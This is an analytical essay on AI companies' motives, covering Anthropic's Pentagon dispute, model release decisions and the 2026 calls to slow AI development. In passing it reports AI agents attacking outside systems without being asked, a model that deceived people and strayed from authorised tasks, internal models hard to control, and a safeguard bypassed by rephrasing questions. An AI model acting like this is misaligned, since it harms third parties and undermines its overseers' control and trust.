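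In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, because their actions hardly fit their stated fear that the company would sabotage their systems. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a contract: "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos.

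The majority in Washington accepted that the Pentagon acted because of the contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, which supports this view. The refusal of the term explains ending a contract well, but it does not explain as well why thousands of contractors were forbidden to use Claude in work unrelated to defence. Lin's account explains that ban better.

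The Washington ruling's definition of manipulation could affect other AI developers. Anthropic cannot switch off a model the Pentagon is running, but it shapes the behaviour of each new version through training, and the majority found this enough to meet the definition, which "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Any developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests might therefore meet it too. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

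On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic has no legal force.

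### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $14 billion that February. The blacklisting was a much larger threat. Anthropic told the court that being blacklisted could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the blacklisting meant for them.

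The feared losses did not stop Anthropic's growth. Its annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by about the start of June, according to Particle News. Lin had blocked most of the measures since 26 March. The quarrel also brought Anthropic attention, and CNBC reported that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban. But the Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*), and Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of lasting harm to its reputation however the case ends.

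The loss that executives expected is better evidence of their motives than the loss they suffered. Hegseth had warned them of the designation two days before they refused. They may have thought he was bluffing, so their decision to keep to their position after he acted is stronger evidence than the first refusal. Concern for customers and staff could explain some of their firmness, but it is hard to believe that a company interested only in revenue would have risked billions over two uses its customer said it wasn't planning.

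The refusal was also more consistent with Anthropic's security argument than Amodei's critics allowed. The company was denying its own government some uses of Claude, but his version of the argument has always included a fear that democracies will abuse AI themselves. He had also acted on his views about China, and says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

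Anthropic's refusal is harder to reconcile with the participation argument, which it uses to justify developing frontier AI rather than leaving that to its rivals. It was willing to let a rival supply the armed forces, and OpenAI took its place at the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic could answer that its refusal influenced the terms its rivals accepted. Altman's eagerness to say that OpenAI had similar limits is some evidence for this.

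### Google's pledge

In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, and it let its Maven contract expire. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles. Google also lacked some of the required certifications, so it might have lost anyway.

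On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it would not pursue. In a blog post, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which leaves the company to decide case by case. The post was a considerable change for Hassabis, because he and DeepMind's other founders had reportedly obtained a promise in 2014 that Google would keep their technology out of military use.

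Google dropped both its ban on weapons and its ban on surveillance that broke international norms. The security framing could justify dropping the weapons ban, but it gives less reason to drop the surveillance ban, which a company that wanted to help democracies defend themselves could have kept. Dropping both fits the commercial framing better, although Google's managers may simply have wanted fewer rules to interpret.

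Five months later Google, OpenAI and xAI received Pentagon agreements of up to $200 million each, similar in size to Anthropic's. Google's parent had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, so the agreement alone can't explain the change, but Google also competes with Amazon and Microsoft for much larger government cloud contracts. OpenAI had removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. All four companies were willing to sell AI to the armed forces, and Anthropic differed only in giving up the business over two exceptions.

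### Holding back Mythos

Companies also reveal their priorities when they decide whether to release a model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. It later extended access to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

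Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Approved organisations could use the same model with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue the nine-week wait cost, but we can estimate a rough upper limit. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion only towards the end of the period, and even at that rate, nine weeks would bring in about $8 billion. If a general release in April had raised sales by 10%, the wait cost at most about $0.8 billion.

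The real figure may be much lower, because Anthropic was short of computing power, and a company whose computers are already busy loses little by not offering another model that would need them. Fable 5 costs customers twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8 (Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)), which suggests that it is expensive to run.

Anthropic gave up even less of its lead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's staff could keep using the model for research while customers waited. Restricting access therefore reduced the danger of misuse by outsiders, but not the danger that a model might escape its developer's control from inside the company.

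Every framing gives some reason for the restriction, which protected the public, gave mainly friendly organisations a head start, set an example for rivals and advertised a powerful product. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic takes cyberattacks seriously, but we can infer little from it about which reason mattered most.

Anthropic's motives conflicted more in the June release, because it was preparing to sell shares and its safeguards were new. Researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors, soon found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities from Fable 5 by rephrasing a question. Roytburg, citing media reports, writes that they told the White House. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known one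 of its kind under American export controls.

Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without any trick. Dozens of security executives sided with Anthropic. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, Fortune (2026) reported.

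If other models could already do the same, Fable 5 added little danger and the release was reasonable. But Anthropic had justified the release by pointing to the model's safeguards, and outsiders got around one of them within days. A company without an upcoming share sale might have let a few more outsiders test the safeguards before release.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to tasks they had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

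Customers therefore waited about four to six weeks longer than OpenAI had planned. The company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, or just under $6 billion every six weeks, so a new flagship model that raised sales by 10% would have added about $0.6 billion in six weeks. The *Journal* later reported that OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown between the end of September and the end of November. The delay may be part of the reason, but competition from Anthropic could also explain it.

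OpenAI may also have lost a chance to hold first place for a few weeks by releasing a strong model in October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and a week later the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

In the invented example near the start, shelving a lucrative model multiplied the odds that the company was benevolent by five, because a profit-seeking company would seldom do it. But a profit-seeking company would also have had reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had faults that paying customers would notice, and OpenAI's agents had already caused embarrassing incidents, including a breach of an Australian Medicare data portal in June. If a profit-seeking company would have shelved such a model 50% of the time and a benevolent one 70%, the decision multiplies the odds by only 1.4.

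OpenAI still deserves credit for the decision, because it had competitors close behind and was expected to go public. The decision would be stronger evidence if outsiders could confirm that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the same tests its predecessor failed. A few weeks is a short time to correct a model's deceptive behavior, though OpenAI may have been working on the newer model for months.

### Money from the Gulf

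Anthropic's view of authoritarian governments conflicted with its need for capital. CNBC reported that when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. In July 2025, *WIRED* published a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

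Amodei admitted that accepting investment from the Middle East would probably enrich dictators, and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and argued that without this money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.

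He distinguished between taking money and building data centres. A government with a huge data centre on its territory could seize the chips or the models, whereas a shareholder with no special rights could not. He thought taking money was also risky, because investors who might contribute to the next round gain influence over the company. He proposed raising as much as possible without accepting conditions, and turning down investors who asked for any.

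Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026. OpenAI took money from MGX in 2024 and also agreed in May 2025 to help build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. It presented the project as a way to spread democratic AI.

The security framing favored refusing the money, or at least looking harder for it elsewhere, while the commercial framing and the participation argument both favored taking it. Amodei was explaining an unpopular decision to his own staff, so he had a reason to stress the mission, but he was unusually frank about the drawbacks. His message also shows how easily the participation argument can override other principles, because if safety requires being at the frontier, almost anything that pays for staying there can be justified as a safety measure.

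By June 2026 Anthropic's own reserves were larger than the $100 billion Amodei had mentioned. If the company had accepted the money only out of necessity, it would have much less reason to accept more.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The safety policies of several developers allow them to do less if their competitors do.

In a footnote to its 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic made this exception the main rule. Unless it has a clear lead, it now promises to hold back only if every competitor is careful too.

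OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, says the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

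These clauses make sense for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a biological weapon, a second company protects few people by refusing the same question. The clauses make much less sense for loss of control, because each system that could escape control adds to the chance of disaster. If each of two systems had an independent 5% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 9.75%, nearly double the risk from one. Only OpenAI's requirement that an adjustment not meaningfully increase the overall danger addresses this problem, and OpenAI itself decides whether an adjustment meets that requirement.

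Whether Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' precautions applies also depends on how many rivals it has. Suppose it has six serious ones, each with an independent 90% chance of showing that its precautions are adequate. The chance that all six do so is 0.9^6, or 53%, so the promise would apply only about half the time. OpenAI's version is safer in one respect, because it requires the company to stay more careful than the rival it is responding to. Two developers with the same clause therefore could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other.

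OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company loosen its own safety rules if a rival is careless, although its charter had promised to help a rival that took safety seriously. A company would want such a clause whether it was motivated by profit or believed it had to stay in front. Because a company gives up nothing by writing one, outsiders will learn more from the first time a company uses the clause, or has an excuse to use it and declines.

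### Scoring the decisions

In the table, "for" means a framing supported what the company did, "against" means it supported a different choice, and "either" means it could support both. Adding up the rows would be misleading because the decisions had different stakes. Anthropic risked billions by refusing the Pentagon's terms, while Google gave up only a promise.

| Decision | What the company gave up | Civilisational | Commercial | Security | Participation |
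|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Up to $200 million, and billions at risk | For | Against | Either | Against |
| Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledge | A promise | Against | For | For on weapons, either on surveillance | Either |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Perhaps $0.8 billion at most, and almost no lead | For | Either | For | For |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Time for more outside testing | Either | For | Either | For |
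| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Perhaps $0.6 billion and a few weeks | For | Either | Either | For |
| Anthropic accepts Gulf investment | Its earlier caution about authoritarian investors | Either | For | Against | For |
| Developers make safeguards depend on rivals | The certainty of their promises | Either for misuse, against for loss of control | For | Either | For |

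## The calls of September 2026 to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and within 24 hours leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI publicly agreed with him. These companies had raced one another for years. Their leaders now said that AI was advancing too fast, so outsiders could check whether the companies slowed down over the following three months.

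### What led up to the essay

Over the summer, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. By late July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes its claim that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) backed the letter in August, citing fears that competition and debt were driving the two leading companies to rush ahead before society could adapt.

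Late on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the initial stage of training a model. In posts reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The first post had 172 million views within about a week. Hubinger then published his own estimate of the chance of extinction, and Amodei's essay appeared days later.

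The employees' letter came out more than six weeks before Amodei borrowed its title, so the idea of pacing did not begin as an executive's plan for selling shares. But the letter gave executives a commercial reason to listen, because staff who think their company is reckless may leave, as Coxon had just left Anthropic.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI was "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would keep going. In September, he wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

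He gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The attack by OpenAI's agents had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic harm. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

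Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when Musk and others asked for one, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He wrote that studying them to learn how to align powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models have the faults researchers need to understand, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

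This is a good argument about alignment research, and it resembles Bostrom's advice to pause only once there is an advanced system to test, but it is less convincing about government. Systems for licensing evaluators and verifying treaties take years to set up, and legislators don't need a dangerous model to study before they begin, so they could have started in 2023. If they had, the laws and agreements that Amodei now wants would be easier to get.

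If he is right about what the extra time would achieve, there is a strong case for delay even for someone who cares only about people now alive. By the rule given earlier, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to below about 8.6%.

### The three steps and the conditions about China

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

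1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models, as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

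Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second step needs government support, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei stressed that pacing would not stop training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

He also set conditions about China. According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and that democracies must stay ahead. He wanted to keep the export controls on advanced chips, act more strongly against distillation, and try to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development. He promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the developers' commercial advantage or America's lead.

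Under these terms, American companies would slow down but keep their lead. Someone afraid of both AI and China would propose such terms, and so would someone who mainly wanted to stay ahead.

### What the other leaders agreed to

The other leaders committed to very little in their replies. Altman accepted the first step by pledging to adopt "independent evaluators with employee-like access". Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis thought "the direction is correct" but that the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Neither Musk nor Hassabis promised anything that anyone could check. In these replies, none of the three named a model his company would delay or a rate of progress it would not exceed.

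Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had "a lot of stuff to do" on safety, alignment and cooperation with governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) also linked the decision to fears about AI.

Postponing a share sale doesn't slow research, so the decision is weak evidence about OpenAI's attitude to speed. The delay also let OpenAI avoid an immediate comparison with Anthropic, which was ahead of it commercially. But staying private for longer could make it easier for OpenAI to slow down later, because a private company has no daily share price to protect.

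Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* notes that investors took the calls seriously enough for AI shares to fall the following week. It adds that AI investment may reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a slowdown could hurt the wider economy as well as the AI companies.

The White House had the same economic reason to object. Trump dismissed the warnings as a "HOAX" designed to help China, and David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The voluntary accord that Trump signed two weeks later included outside evaluators, so his administration accepted something like Amodei's first step but rejected the slowdown.

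### Why competitors would ask for restraint

One explanation is that the leaders were frightened. Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticising technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei means what he says, though he doesn't say the same of Altman or Musk. Fear would also explain why Amodei reversed his position soon after two developments that alarmed him. But we can't infer from fear alone how much money or speed any of them would give up.

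Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. This is compatible with real fear, and it explains why Amodei called for a joint slowdown. Embedded evaluators would help if the companies' main problem is distrust of each other, but a true prisoner's dilemma would need something stronger, such as a law.

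Experts and analysts told the Associated Press that the calls appeared to be an attempt by Anthropic and OpenAI to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and the midterm elections were weeks away. Global Times noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after Reuters reported that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion. Zhang Xiaorong, a Beijing analyst, suggested to the newspaper that Anthropic could use the slowdown to present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership.

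Zhang's theory fits the financial results badly. Anthropic's revenue was higher in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, so it didn't need an excuse for weak growth. A warning that the whole industry should slow down is also an odd way to attract investors, and it came just before AI shares fell. The political explanation is more plausible, because a company that expects new laws has good reason to appear responsible before legislators write them. But a company that sincerely wanted better laws would also speak up then, so the timing doesn't show whether the warning was sincere.

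Global Times concludes that the American companies want to protect their lead, noting that they called for a slowdown while buying vast amounts of computing power. Anthropic had agreed to deals worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, and to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. But a company can slow its research and still need a great deal of computing power to serve customers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI.

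Pacing would not necessarily protect a leader, either. If a law made every company wait at a certain capability level until its safeguards were good enough, the leader would get there first and wait while the others caught up. A slowdown protects a lead only if it also holds back the companies behind. The newspaper's accusation is therefore more convincing when applied to Amodei's conditions for China, which would restrict Chinese companies' access to chips, than to his proposals for American rivals.

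The main objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is that companies should not set the pace of AI development at all, whatever their motives. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. He predicts that an evaluator who sits among Anthropic's staff and earns a fifth as much as they do will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He also complains that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

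That last complaint is weaker than the others, because OpenAI's delay did not slow its models. Karpf is also too harsh when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because even the September essay called on governments to make other companies accept evaluators. Karpf's doubts about evaluators whom a company invites and could later send away were harder to answer before some of those evaluators had started work.

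### What the embedded evaluators found

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which fulfilled, at least in outline, the one specific promise Altman had made in September. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), these groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

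On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR believed that help from AI explained most of the acceleration, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports. It added that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the pace of progress.

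Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen looks too pessimistic so far, because a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish this just before a record share sale. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean the public has to trust the evaluators about the most important question they examined. METR also has no power to order Anthropic to change anything.

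If the finding is right and Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it did in 2025, it would have to halve its speed just to return to a pace that many people already considered too fast.

### Whether anyone slowed down

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press in September that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI representatives also said they had talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at about the same time, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the pause did not delay a new flagship model for long.

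Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares began trading ten days later, after a record share sale that raised $81 billion. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). For more than two months after the essay, customers would have noticed little sign of a slowdown. These releases don't prove that the September statements were insincere, because companies may have trained the models earlier and pacing development still allows releases.

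Many employees were more worried than these releases suggest. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

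Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Delaying a release while a company's own researchers keep using the model slows sales, but not the process that worries Amodei most.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he announced steps that did affect internal work:

- Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next models in November but put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if necessary.
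- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving future models.
- Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior.
- It had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

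Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, emphasizes the pause in releases most. The postponed training is better evidence of a change in attitude, because it delays the next model for both Anthropic's own researchers and its customers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei also said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the delay uses up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

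The six-week delay is short relative to the danger Amodei described. In September, he wanted an extra year or two, and six weeks is at most about a ninth of that. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks every year, a company moving at twice its old rate would still average about 1.8 times its old rate. Research on existing models will also continue during the delay.

The 14-day wait requires even less sacrifice, since researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Its value depends on whether two weeks of testing can reveal a fault before the new model can influence its successor. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it may get longer.

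Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The rise may have had other causes, but it was worth far more than the company is likely to lose in sales from a six-week delay. The delay is still evidence of caution, because AI shares had fallen after Amodei's first essay and he couldn't have counted on a rise this time.

### The five principles

The second essay also proposed what Congress should require of every frontier developer. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the proposals:

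1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
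4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, for example by making companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that refuses to go along with the others could endanger the public. This largely answers Karpf's charge that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself.

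The proposals are also much stronger than the bill Anthropic had circulated in October. Testers would need a licence, and decisions to block a model would go through an administrative process, which suggests that an agency could act without first getting a court's approval. Amodei wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points.

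Anthropic may risk little for now by supporting such a law, because the president will probably block it. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation Congress passes. Lobbying Republicans for the votes to override a veto would be better evidence that Anthropic wants to be bound by the law.

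Mowshowitz objects that the plan rests on an assumption Amodei doesn't argue for, that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, getting every rival to copy them would not be enough, and Anthropic would still have sped up the race by taking part.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody has settled what pacing means. Twelve days before the second essay, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warned that without worked-out methods of enforcement, policymakers would eventually reach for a flawed one. Each of the obvious methods has a weakness:

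- A waiting period is easy to describe and check, but it does little if it is short.
- A cap on the computing power that laboratories use for research, which Parrack gives as an example, would limit speed more directly. Inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving customers.
- Capability thresholds would restrict only models that are dangerous, but Anthropic has admitted that its own tests often can't show whether a model has crossed one.

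Amodei's outline relies on waiting periods and thresholds, and its speed limit does not yet have a number.

### What companies did alone, and what waits on others

Anthropic's prospectus presents pacing as a joint task for the industry, and most of Amodei's plan does depend on other people. The table shows how things stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who has to act | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
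| Embedded evaluators | Each company alone | In place at Anthropic, agreed at OpenAI |
| Pause in training | Each company alone | OpenAI reported one in September, and Anthropic has put off its next run until at least January |
| Wait before a new model does AI research | Each company alone | 14 days at Anthropic |
| Compulsory testing and power to block models | Congress and the president | Proposed |
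| Limit on the industry's rate of progress | Congress, or companies with the government's permission | Proposed, without a figure |
| Limits shared with China | Both governments | An incident hotline and talks, but no limits |

The measures that companies took alone gave outsiders more information and delayed some work by a few weeks. Those that could slow the whole field for a year or more all depend on action by others. We would expect this pattern if companies faced the prisoner's dilemma Martin describes, but also if they wanted credit for caution without giving up much. A longer delay by one company while rivals kept releasing models would help distinguish these explanations. Amodei may provide such a test, since he has promised to extend his delay if safety work is behind schedule in January.

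He sets demanding conditions for going further. In the second essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, he said he would support a pause if it came with a verifiable worldwide freeze that included China, and he warned against the United States delaying on its own. The two statements are compatible if he thinks the condition cannot be met for now, but the second does say what would change his position.

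If Parrack is right that America's lead in computing power means it can safely pace AI development, then American security doesn't require a condition as strict as Amodei's for a moderate slowdown, though it might for a complete stop.

The condition may also be hard to combine with Amodei's other demands. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat works only if China can avoid the penalty by agreeing. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls, but if the controls will stay whatever China does, they give it no reason to accept limits on its own AI.
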